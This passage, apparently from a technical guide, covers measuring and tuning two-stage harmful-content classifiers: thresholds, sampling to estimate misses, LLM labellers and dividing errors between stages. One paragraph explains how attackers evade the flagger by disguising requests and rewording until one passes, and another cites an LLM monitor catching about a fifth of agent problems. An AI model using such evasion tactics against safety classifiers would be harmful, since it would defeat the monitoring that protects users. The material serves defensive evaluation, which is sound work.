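The X-ray results also bear on whether to lower a flagger's threshold. Lowering it improves accuracy if the judge discriminates better than the flagger, and the only drawback is that the judge has more items to review. If the flagger discriminates better, raising the threshold can improve accuracy and reduce the judge's workload.

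### When the judge reacts to the flagger

So far, we have assumed that the judge's threshold stays where the operator set it. When the judge is a person, the threshold may move, and the person's attention is limited. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed automatic alarms in cockpits, power plants and factories, where a person checks each alarm before acting. They modelled the alarm and the person as two noisy, partly correlated detectors. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold was not the best for the alarm and the person together, and that taking the person's workload into account could bring large gains.

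*Adjusting Alerting Thresholds* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm that detects the slightest trace of smoke. It should save lives, but it may go off so often that people ignore it, leaving them less safe than before.

This is the main objection to the lenient flagger recommended above. The cost calculation assigns one unit to each review, however many there are, and assumes that the quality of review stays the same. In the example, the lower threshold sends the judge 990 harmful items instead of 950. If the longer queue reduced the judge's recall from 90% to 86.4%, the system would catch 855 harmful items, as many as before, for more than three times the work. The objection has less force when the judge is a language model with enough computing power, because a model doesn't get tired.

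Robinson and Sorkin's contingent-criterion model, also from 1985, describes how the second detector should respond to the first. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out its formulas. The judge sees every item and uses one threshold after a flag and a stricter one when there is no flag. System recall is then

r₁ × (judge's recall on flagged items) + (1 − r₁) × (judge's recall on unflagged items),

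and the false-positive rate has the same form. A two-stage harm classifier never shows the judge unflagged items, so the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the product rule.

The model also shows that the second term would add little. The best β for the judge depends on how likely an item is to be harmful given the flagger's decision. With the invented costs, β is 6.6 for flagged items (one in 54 is harmful) and about 2,400 for unflagged items (one in 19,000 is harmful). If the judge had the same d′ on unflagged items, it would recover about 18 of the 50 harmful items that the flagger missed and wrongly judge 36 harmless ones to be harmful. At a minute per item, reviewing the unflagged items would take around 870 hours for each harmful item recovered.

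The judge's best threshold also changes when the flagger's does. At 99% flagging recall, only one queued item in 173 is harmful, so the judge should require a likelihood ratio about three times as high as before. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) notes that people move their thresholds in the right direction, but typically by less than is optimal under the model.

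A second stage can also make a system worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones. Swensson cites a 1964 analysis by Pollack and Madans of two independent detectors that must both give a positive result. If one is much weaker than the other, the pair's ROC curve lies between their separate curves, so the stronger detector would do better alone.

The image-and-text monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested may be such a case. Its first stage, with 88.9% recall and a 2.6% false-positive rate, had a d′ of 3.16. Adding a judge cut recall to 29.9% and false positives to zero out of 117 harmless requests. Since z(0) is undefined, Wixted recommends counting half an error instead of none, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. On that estimate, the judge raised the threshold and also made the system less discriminating. But 117 requests are too few to be sure. A true false-positive rate of one in 9,000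 would leave d′ at 3.16, and a test of this size could easily record zero errors at that rate.

Strict agreement also performs worse than an ideal rule that Bartlett and McCarley describe, which weights each detector's evidence by its d′. Under this rule, the combined d′ of independent detectors is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. Two detectors with d′ values of 3.29 and 3.61 would reach 4.88 together, enough to catch 94% of harmful items at the example's false-positive rate of 0.05%, compared with 85.5% under strict agreement. A real two-stage system can't get all of that gain, because the judge doesn't score every item and the two stages' errors overlap. Giving the judge the flagger's score instead of just a flag could recover some of it.

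### Detecting harm and naming it

A judge often has to say what kind of harm an item contains as well as whether it is harmful. Radiologists have a similar problem when they must say where on an image a spot is. Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975), in *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, derived a way to predict how often an observer gets both answers right from the ordinary ROC curve, and confirmed it by experiment. For M equally likely possibilities, the share of signals that the observer both detects and identifies correctly is

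J = H − [(M − 1) ÷ M] × ∫ [1 − H(x)] ÷ (1 − x) dx,

where the integral runs from x = 0 to x = F, and H(x) is recall at a false-positive rate of x.

The formula assumes the observer has a separate detector for each possibility and reports the possibility with the strongest evidence. A wrong answer occurs when noise in one of the other detectors exceeds the evidence for the true signal. This is rare when the threshold is high, because noise seldom exceeds it, and becomes more common as the threshold falls.

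For the example's judge, with a d′ of 3.61 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the integral is about 0.002. The formula therefore predicts fewer than two wrong categories among the 950 harmful items in the queue, however many categories there are, but the example has 86 such errors. Chance confusion between unrelated categories can't explain so many, so the likely cause is categories that resemble each other, such as harassment and hate speech. An operator with errors like these should clarify the definitions or train the judge on borderline cases, since changing the threshold would do little.

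The formula assumes that the signals are unrelated and equally easy to detect. *Detection and recognition* (Parasuraman, Richer and Beatty, 1982) tested it under conditions close to these. Ten people listened for faint tones in noise, rated how sure they were that they had heard one, and named which of two or four tones it was. The formula's predictions were consistently a little too high. With four possible tones, it predicted that listeners would confidently detect and correctly name 39% of the tones, and they managed 37%. An earlier experiment with patterns that appeared gradually on a spectrogram supported the same kind of prediction, according to *Temporal Factors in Sonar Target Classification* (Swets, 1979).

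Parasuraman and colleagues also found that listeners named the tone less accurately when they were less sure they had heard it. With four tones, they were right 81% of the time when sure, 56% when they thought they had probably heard one and 52% when they thought they probably hadn't. Guessing would give 25%. For a harm classifier, this suggests that the flagger's choice of category will be least reliable on items just above its threshold. The judge should be free to change the category, particularly after an operator lowers the threshold and many more of these items arrive.

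A post can also break two rules. *Observer Performance in Detecting Multiple Radiographic Signals* (Metz, Starr and Lusted, 1975) extended the approach to images containing no bead, one bead or two, and six observers' results followed the predictions well. If the same model held for the flagger and each violation gave independent evidence, the flagger would miss 5% of posts with one violation but only 0.05² ÷ 0.95, or about 0.3%, of posts with two. A test set full of posts that break several rules would therefore overstate how well a flagger catches posts that break only one.

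### Where the simple model fails

The curve calculations above assume that harmful and harmless scores are equally spread out. Harmful scores may well vary more, since harmful content includes both blatant and disguised examples. If so, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a line with a slope below 1, whereas the simple model requires a slope of 1. Swets (1986) preferred models that let the slope vary, because slopes vary in real data. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 for three small language models, although the task was to tell their correct answers from incorrect ones, not to detect harm.

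An unequal spread could change the threshold example considerably. Suppose the slope, s, is 0.6 and the flagger still has 95% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. A version of d′ that allows for unequal spread is d_a = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]. It comes to 3.19, close to the earlier 3.29. Yet reaching 99% recall now requires a false-positive rate of about 31% instead of 17%, and the judge receives 306,000 items instead of 171,000. Because one pair of rates is not enough to predict the effect of a new threshold, the operator has to measure the flagger at several thresholds, including some near the one it plans to use.

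The scores may not be normal either. Rescaling them without changing their order leaves the ROC curve unchanged, but the shape of the extreme tail matters. A false-positive rate of 0.05% depends on scores 3.3 standard deviations above the harmless average, where a model fitted to typical items may be far off. Wixted recommends measuring the area under the ROC curve, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. This area equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 99% for the example's flagger. But it covers every threshold, including many that no operator would use, so it is a poor guide to performance at very low false-positive rates.

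Some settings that appear to move only the threshold also change discriminability. Cacioli found this for temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. An operator who changes a judge's temperature therefore needs to remeasure both of the judge's error rates.

Adversaries are a more serious problem because they can change the harmful distribution. If attackers learn to disguise their requests enough to lower the average harmful score by one standard deviation, the example flagger's recall drops from 95% to 74%. Restoring it would require flagging 26% of harmless items. With the threshold unchanged, the false-positive rate stays at 5% and the number of flags barely changes, because nearly all of them are false alarms, so operators would see little sign of the problem in routine logs. Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If each new wording had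 an independent 14.5% chance of getting through the whole system, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five attempts. Operators therefore need new attacks to measure how well the classifier handles current attackers, because a d′ measured on last year's attacks may be out of date.

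## Estimating each stage's error rates from samples

The calculations so far have assumed known error rates. An operator has to estimate them from items with reference labels, and the items that are easiest to label give misleading estimates.

### When only flagged items have labels

Suppose experts label only the 50,900 flagged items in the running example and find 950 harmful ones. Because every labeled item was flagged, the flagger's recall and false-positive rate both appear to be 100%. The judge upheld 855 of the 950 harmful items, so its recall is 90%. The system's recall also appears to be 90%, but it is really 85.5%. Precision and the judge's own error rates are still correct, because they depend only on flagged items.

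Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. The bias is worse if labels come only from upheld items, for example because only people whose posts were removed file appeals. The judge's recall then also appears to be 100%.

Verification bias is common in medicine, where doctors tend to order an invasive reference test only after a first test comes back positive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had verification bias their authors hadn't recognised.

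Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented screening programme for 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among each group's biopsied patients to the whole group, which gives an estimated 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (400 × 5/40). The corrected recall is 67 ÷ (67 + 50), or 57%.

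For a flagger, the correction is

recall = F × h₁ ÷ (F × h₁ + U × h₀),

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, and h₁ and h₀ are the harmful shares among the labelled items in each group.

The correction assumes labels are missing at random, meaning that among items with the same flagger result, a harmful item is as likely to get a label as a harmless one. User reports break this assumption. Suppose moderators label 500 unflagged items because users complained about them, and 10 turn out to be harmful. Scaling that 2% up to all 949,100 unflagged items gives about 19,000 misses and a recall below 5%, although the flagger actually missed 50. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* gives a formal version of the correction that handles this problem by also conditioning on whatever else influenced the choice of cases to verify.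 An operator could scale up reported and unreported items separately if some unreported items also have labels.

The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few items. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected recall from 57% to 77%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no false negatives and reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single false negative would have lowered to 70%.

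No correction is possible without labels on unflagged items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two hypothetical platforms that have the same flagged items. The unflagged items are all harmless on one platform and all harmful on the other. Labels on the flagged items are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish the platforms.

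### Sampling what the flagger let through

Lawyers have the same problem when a court orders a company to hand over every relevant document. Software or search terms pick out candidates, and reviewers read only those. To check for missed documents, the lawyers run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents they did not hand over. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population.

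In Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a patent dispute over a portable cooling fan, the sample contained 2,397 of 590,706 documents, and two of those sampled were relevant, according to the decision on FindLaw. That rate implies about 490 missed documents in the full set, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60 to 1,800. The set included documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers read and rejected, according to the decision's definition as quoted by the law firm Sidley, so the sample measures the losses of both stages together. In the running example, the equivalent set has 998,645 items, of which 145 are harmful. To learn each stage's share, the operator has to sample the unflagged and the cleared items separately.

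Samples of about 2,400 are customary because they estimate a proportion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. In the example, 2 percentage points of the unflagged items is 19,000 items, a margin far too wide for detecting 50 harmful ones. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of this size give only a coarse estimate of recall, enough to reveal a major failure but not to guarantee success.

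Even a random sample of 10,000 unflagged items would contain only about half a miss on average. It would contain no misses 59% of the time, which would make the flagger look perfect. It would contain exactly one miss 31% of the time, and scaling that up would give an estimate of 95 misses and a recall of 91%.

A sample with no misses still puts an upper limit on the share of harmful items. By the rule of three, if n random items include no harmful ones, the harmful share is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. At that share, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. To show with this confidence that 949,100 unflagged items contain at most 100 misses, the operator needs about 28,500 labels with no misses among them. If the flagged items contain 950 harmful ones, the flagging stage's recall is then at least 90.5%.

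However, this test would usually fail in the example. With 50 real misses, a sample of 28,500 contains 1.5 of them on average, and the chance of finding none is only 22%. Finding one miss would raise the limit to about 160, and finding two would raise it to about 210. The operator would need about 112,000 labels for a roughly 60% chance of showing that there are no more than 100 misses. Planning for a sample with no misses makes sense only if the flagger is much better than the target requires.

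A cleverer test could reduce the number of labels only by a limited amount. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of labels for any audit that is valid wherever the misses are, even if the auditor chooses each item using the labels so far. If the audit must be able to rule out 100 or more misses with 95% confidence, and must succeed 95% of the time when there are none, it needs labels for at least about 8,500 unflagged items on average. The simple random sample needs just over three times as many.

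Recall depends on how many harmful items the flagger caught as well as how many it missed, so a limit on misses is not enough to calculate it. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. This matters most when harm is rare. In the example, 50 misses are 0.005% of the unflagged items but 5% of the harmful ones.

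### Sampling near the threshold

Most of the flagger's misses should have scores just below its threshold. On the simple normal model from the previous section, lowering the threshold to reach 99% recall would flag about 120,000 more items, including 40 of the 50 misses. The 829,100 items still unflagged would contain only 10 misses. An operator can therefore label more items from the band near the threshold and correct for the imbalance with inverse-probability weights, so that an item with a one in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 items.

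The table compares three ways to spend 28,500 labels, with the standard error of the estimated number of misses.

| Labels near the threshold | Labels elsewhere | Misses found, on average | Estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,600 | 24,900 | 1.5 | 50 ± 40 |
| 12,500 | 16,000 | 4.4 | 50 ± 29 |
| 27,500 | 1,000 | 9.2 | 50 ± 92 |

The first row approximates a uniform sample, which would need about 53,000 labels to match the second row's precision. If the normal model holds, the operator could cut the number of labels by about two thirds by using ideal weights for every score.

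The method in the last row finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate. Each item from outside the band counts as 829, so a single miss there pushes the estimate above 800, but this happens in only about one sample in 80. The other samples give an estimate of about 40 with a deceptively small error.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a policy. Items are more likely to be selected if they have more views or higher scores from a safety model, and a small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation,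 weighting by score made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself did.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same platform applies inverse-probability weights to a two-stage system for low-quality content. A model passes some items automatically and sends the rest to reviewers. The system audits a sample of the passed items and logs each one's chance of selection. The estimated miss rate is the weighted number of harmful items that the model passed, divided by the weighted number of all harmful items. It was 13.18% when the model passed 42% of the items it saw. The model saw only items that earlier filters had left undecided, so the figure excludes anything those filters missed. The team also caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but tends to understate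 misses among rarely audited items.

An error-rate estimate can look precise even when it relies on few labels far from the threshold. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) validates a model that identifies mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, but samples only 25 reports from the lowest-scoring group. The model's 27 correct rejections in the sample represent about 1,477 reports. Its one miss counts as 4.9 reports, but a miss in the lowest-scoring group would have counted as about 59.

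Sampling schemes can also adapt as labels arrive. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) develops one for problems with as few as one positive in a million items. After each round, the scheme updates its estimate of where the positives are and adjusts the sampling to match. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses a related method for rare image categories when very few labels can be collected.

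### When the reference labels are wrong

So far, every label has been correct. Suppose instead that the labeller marks 0.1% of harmless items as harmful. Across the 949,050 harmless items that the flagger let through, the labeller would report 949 false misses. Even if it also found all 50 real misses, the flagger's recall would appear to be 49% instead of 95%. The labeller would have to be wrong about fewer than one in 19,000 harmless items for the real misses to outnumber the false ones.

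Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect tests in 1978. If p is the share of items that the labeller calls harmful, r its recall and f its false-positive rate, then

true share = (p − f) ÷ (r − f).

Suppose the labeller has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It calls 0.1047% of the unflagged items harmful, and applying the formula to this rate gives back 0.0053%, or 50 harmful items.

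To use the formula, the operator has to know f almost exactly. The formula gives 156 misses if the operator estimates f at 0.09%, but minus 3 if the estimate is 0.105%. Estimating f well enough to get the number of misses within about 25 would take about 1.8 million harmless items whose labels are certain, which is more than the platform receives. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when f is at least about a tenth of the measured rate. Here f is 95% of the measured rate, so the correction is necessary, but the operator can't estimate f precisely enough for it to be useful.

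Having experts check the items that the labeller calls harmful works much better. In a random sample of 28,500 unflagged items, there would be only about 30 of these, so experts can examine them all. The labeller and the experts then form another two-stage classifier, with the weaknesses described earlier. If the experts wrongly confirmed one in 20 of the labeller's mistakes, about 47 false misses would remain across the platform, nearly as many as the real ones. The experts would also never see harmful items that the labeller had called harmless. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that dividing the upper limit on misses by the labeller's lowest plausible recall accounts for those items. If that recall is 90%, a limit of 100 misses becomes 111.

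The recall figure has to be for harmful content the flagger missed. A labeller that catches 90% of harmful content on an ordinary test may catch far less of this content, because whatever hid an item from one model can hide it from another. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked AI agents handling customer transactions and caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. If such a checker finds no problems, that result puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

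### Language models as labellers

Many operators now use a language model to produce reference labels. The research literature calls this model a judge, but "labeller" avoids confusion with the system's second stage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to these labels and estimate the labeller's error rates from a calibration set that people have labelled. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

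[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r) ÷ m₁] ÷ (r − f)².

Here θ is the true harmful share, n is the number of items the model labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful calibration items. When harm is rare, θ² is tiny, so nearly all the calibration items should be harmless. For the unflagged items in the example, the best ratio is about 2,000 harmless items to one harmful. In the judge's queue, where harm is more common, the best ratio is between five and six to one.

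The correction is also more useful in the queue than among the unflagged items. Suppose the model labels every flagged item and the operator has 2,000 harmless and 200 harmful calibration items, drawn at random from those in the queue. The estimated number of harmful items in the queue is then 950 ± 45. For the unflagged items, a calibration set of the same size gives an estimate of 50 ± 750.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the model's labels on all the items and uses a random sample of human labels to correct their average. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a refined version, PPI++, as

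estimate = human average + λ × (model's average on all items − model's average on the human-labelled items).

If the model labels a smaller share of the human-labelled sample as harmful than of the rest, the sample probably contains unusually little harm, and the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the model's labels match the human ones. If the model is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate is close to the average of the human labels.

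With the labeller described above, this method would cut the variance of the estimated harmful share in the judge's queue by about 85%, the same reduction as collecting six or seven times as many human labels. Among the unflagged items it would cut the variance by only 4%, because nearly everything the labeller marks as harmful there is harmless. Using the judge's own verdicts in place of the model's labels would cut the variance in the example's queue by 56%, without running a separate labeller.

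Prediction-powered inference needs calibration items drawn from the population being studied. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased even when the calibration set has a different mix of items, as long as the labeller's errors depend only on the true label. This condition seems unlikely to hold for harmful content, because some harmless items are much harder to label than others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, measured a classifier's error rates on 164 pairs and used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs, including a kind that was not in the calibration set. The paper describes the assumption that the rates carry over as plausible but untested.

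Fiedler tested what happens when such an assumption fails. He had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one grader's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The correction divides by this difference, so a low value magnifies any mismatch in error rates. Using one calibration set for both models can then make the worse one look better, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value.

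PPI++ performed better than Rogan–Gladen in Fiedler's simulations, and he cites earlier work that found it more efficient for yes-or-no labels. For a harm classifier, the safest course is to have people label a random sample from each group of items and to apply PPI++ within each group. Both methods still need human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate how many are needed for a given precision, and treats expert ratings as the standard in safety assessment.

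### When no label can be trusted

When even experts disagree about what is harmful, a latent-class model can treat the true label as unknown and infer it from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect labellers. With two labellers there are five unknowns: the base rate, two recalls and two false-positive rates. The data provide only three independent numbers, because the shares of the four possible pairs of labels must add up to 100%. With a third labeller there are seven unknowns and seven numbers, which is just enough if the labellers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

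This independence is hard to defend for language models, which may have been trained on much of the same text. If two of three models wrongly called the same 0.01% of harmless items harmful, they would agree on 95 false misses among the unflagged items, compared with 50 real ones. The latent-class model could easily treat that agreement as evidence of harm. Latent-class models are better suited to the judge's queue, where harm is common enough for correct agreement to outweigh shared mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a language model and constrains how bad the language model can be.

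Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two detectors' finds to estimate the total number of harmful items, including those both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals by tagging and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in a second catch have tags. If the detectors find n₁ and n₂ harmful items, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives Chapman's version for small counts, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1.

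Suppose a second detector searches everything in the example and finds 600 harmful items, 570 of which the flagger also found. The estimated total number of harmful items is 950 × 600 ÷ 570 = 1,000, which matches the true total. The flagger caught 95% of the second detector's finds, the same as its actual recall.

The method works here only because the detectors are independent among harmful items. If both find blatant harm easily, the overlap might be 590, and the estimated total falls to 966. The flagger then appears to have missed 16 items instead of 50. With user reports, the estimated total can instead be far too high. If the platform removes flagged posts before anyone sees them, users can report only what remains, so the overlap is small.

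An operator can allow for dependence with an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent detectors and higher when they tend to find the same items. In the case with 590 shared finds, the data are consistent with any odds ratio from 1 to 7, and the estimated number of misses ranges from 16 to 53. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains that using a random sample as the second "detector" guarantees independence. But a random sample contains few harmful items, so this takes about as much work as an elusion test.

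False finds also distort the estimate. If half the items on the second detector's list are harmless and the flagger flagged none of those, the estimated total doubles. Someone therefore has to verify the finds, but this takes much less work than searching a million items for misses.

Results with capture–recapture are mixed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) used a related estimator to decide when lawyers could stop looking for documents. In simulations, a cautious version reached about the same recall as earlier methods with less reading. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites another study, which used language models to count labelling errors and got valid but very wide intervals. For a harm classifier, capture–recapture is most useful as a warning. If a second detector finds many verified items that the flagger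 missed, the flagger's recall is poor, whatever the exact total.

### A sampling plan for the million items

The operator in the example can measure both stages with about 40,000 labels. The table gives expected results with standard errors, assuming correct labels.

| Items to label | Number labelled | Harmful items found, on average | What the sample measures |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Upheld by the judge (1,355) | all | 855 | System precision (63%), false confirmations (500), wrong categories (86) |
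| Cleared by the judge (49,545) | 10,000 at random | 19 | False dismissals (95 ± 19) |
| Unflagged, near the threshold (120,000) | 12,500 at random | 4.2 | Missed at flagging (50 ± 29), together with the next row |
| Unflagged, elsewhere (829,100) | 16,000 at random | 0.2 | |

The other rates follow from these counts. The judge's recall is 855 ÷ (855 + 95), or 90%, with a 95% interval from about 87% to 94%. Its false-positive rate is 500 ÷ 49,950, or 1%. The flagger's recall is 950 ÷ (950 + 50), or 95%, and its false-positive rate is 49,950 ÷ 999,000, or 5%. System recall is 85.5%, with an interval from roughly 80% to 92%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged items, even though they received more than two thirds of the labels.

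At one minute each, the labels take about 660 hours, not much less than the 850 hours a human judge needs for the whole queue. A language model could label the last three samples first. If it wrongly called 0.1% of harmless items harmful, experts would need to check only about 60 items from those samples, besides the 1,355 upheld ones. The 60 could rise to a few hundred if the model makes more mistakes on suspicious content. The operator should test the model's recall on harmful items that the system missed but that were found another way, such as through user reports. Those items should not be used in the estimates, because they are not a random sample.

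An operator who needs a guaranteed limit on misses should sample the unflagged items uniformly instead. Suppose the plan above finds four misses near the threshold and none elsewhere. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method for samples drawn from separate groups then gives a 95% upper limit of about 290 misses. A uniform sample of the same size would typically find one or two misses, giving a limit of about 160 or 210, respectively. Sampling mostly near the threshold improves the estimate if the misses are there, but because it samples fewer items elsewhere, more misses could go undetected among them.

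Repeating the plan over four periods of a million items each would halve the standard error on the average number missed at flagging, from 29 to about 15, if neither the flagger nor the attackers changed. If the operator uses the labels to adjust the flagger, the adjusted version needs a fresh sample, because its recall measured on the old sample would probably be too high.

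## Dividing the system's errors between the stages

The system in the example misses 145 harmful items and wrongly confirms about 500 harmless ones. Three methods of dividing these errors between the stages give nearly the same answer for the misses but completely different answers for the false confirmations.

### First failures

A first-failure count assigns each missed harmful item to the stage that missed it. The flagger failed to flag 50 harmful items and the judge cleared another 95, so the flagger accounts for 34% of the misses and the judge for 66%. The operator can estimate both numbers from the samples described in the previous section. The count doesn't depend on assumptions about how a different system would have behaved.

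Dividing the errors between the stages requires the right denominator. Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, traced errors through a system that decides whether a tweet is offensive, then whether the offence has a target, and finally what kind of target it is. The system got everything right on 71.7% of 1,321 tweets. The paper attributes 19.6% of the errors to the first stage, which filters for offensiveness, but its other results suggest a much larger share. The filter's scores imply that it misclassified roughly one tweet in five, and any mistake at that stage makes the final answer wrong. Since 28.3% of all tweets ended up wrong, the filter probably caused about 70% of the errors, and 19.6% looks like the share of all tweets that it misclassified. The same mistake in the running example would put the flagger's share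 of the misses at 5% instead of 34%.

The split can also vary widely between datasets. *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which articles of law apply to a case. A classifier shortlists three articles, and a large language model decides which of them match the facts and then which of the matching articles apply. On Chinese criminal cases, 56.2% of the language model's errors arose at the matching stage and 43.8% at the final choice. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the figures were 18.8% and 81.2%. The European case descriptions are more than 20 times as long, and the right to a fair trial is relevant to many of them, so the model could easily find a match but struggled to decide whether it applied. These shares exclude errors in the shortlist, which, even with the best classifiers,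 omitted about 6% of the correct articles in the Chinese cases and 7% in the European ones.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found a similar dependence on the task. Most failures that later stages couldn't repair began with the opening plan, but GPT-4o introduced errors in 11% of its plans on one benchmark and 40% on another. A moderation team should therefore expect the split to differ between kinds of harm, such as spam and threats.

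### Substituting a perfect stage

To decide which stage to improve, an operator can calculate how many errors would disappear if one stage were perfect and the other stayed the same. A perfect flagger would send all 1,000 harmful items to the judge, which would clear 10% of them, so misses would fall from 145 to 100. With a perfect judge, only the flagger's 50 misses would remain, so misses would fall from 145 to 50.

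The two reductions add up to 140, five short of the total. The other five errors are harmful items that the flagger missed and the judge would have cleared, so perfecting only one stage wouldn't catch them.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) defines this kind of measure for language models in general, as the average error before a change to one stage minus the average error after it. The paper cautions that a drop in errors doesn't make that stage the sole cause, because changing an early stage also changes what later stages receive. In the extreme case, a perfect flagger would send the judge only harmful items, so the operator could remove the judge and have no errors. The figure of 45 assumes that the operator keeps the judge, even though it could then only add errors.

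Researchers in computer vision have used similar tests for years. In *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012) removed one type of false positive at a time from the output of programs that find objects in photographs. Removing every false detection in the background raised average precision, a score from 0 to 1, by only about 0.02 for animals and 0.04 for vehicles. In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) defined six types of error and an "oracle" that corrects each one. They criticised an existing toolkit for keeping earlier corrections in place as it corrected each new type, which exaggerated the importance of the types corrected last. Swapping two types in the order drastically changed how important they seemed.

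An error's type may not show which component failed, either. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that the errors TIDE labels as poor localisation came mainly from the part of the detector that classifies objects.

Removing a stage gives different information from perfecting it. When Chi and colleagues removed the matching stage, accuracy on the Chinese cases fell by just over one point. Removing the final choice lowered it by 28 points, although more of the errors arose at matching. In the running example, the judge causes most of the misses but also prevents more than 49,000 wrongful removals. A stage's share of the errors is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is.

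### Averaging over the order

The example has, on a small scale, the order problem that Bolya and colleagues found. Perfecting the flagger removes 45 misses if the operator does it first and 50 if the judge is already perfect. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages each contributor's effect over every possible order.

| Order of substitution | Misses removed by perfecting the flagger | Misses removed by perfecting the judge |
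|---|---:|---:|
| Flagger first | 45 | 100 |
| Judge first | 50 | 95 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 47.5 | 97.5 |

The averages add up to 145. For a system with n stages, the Shapley value of stage i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other stages, |S| is the number of stages in S, and v(S) is the number of errors that disappear when the stages in S are perfect. With two stages, each order has a weight of one half.

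The replacement does not have to be perfect. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to AI agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small model in all four roles, swapped in a stronger one for every combination of roles, and measured the success rate of all 16 versions. A two-stage classifier needs only four versions, including the existing one.

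For the misses in the example, the three methods give the flagger similar shares: 34% by first failures, 31% by substitution and 33% by the Shapley value. Bolya and colleagues object to any measure that starts from a system with one type of error already fixed, because no real system reaches that state. Their objection applies to half of each Shapley average, which is a good reason to use the plain substitution figures, 45 and 95, when choosing what to improve next. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing responsibility, for example between the team that runs the flagger and a contractor that supplies reviewers, because the shares must add up to the total.

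*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects more broadly that such methods measure hypothetical versions of a system instead of the actual run. A first-failure count avoids this, but it can't divide an error that required both stages to fail.

### False confirmations

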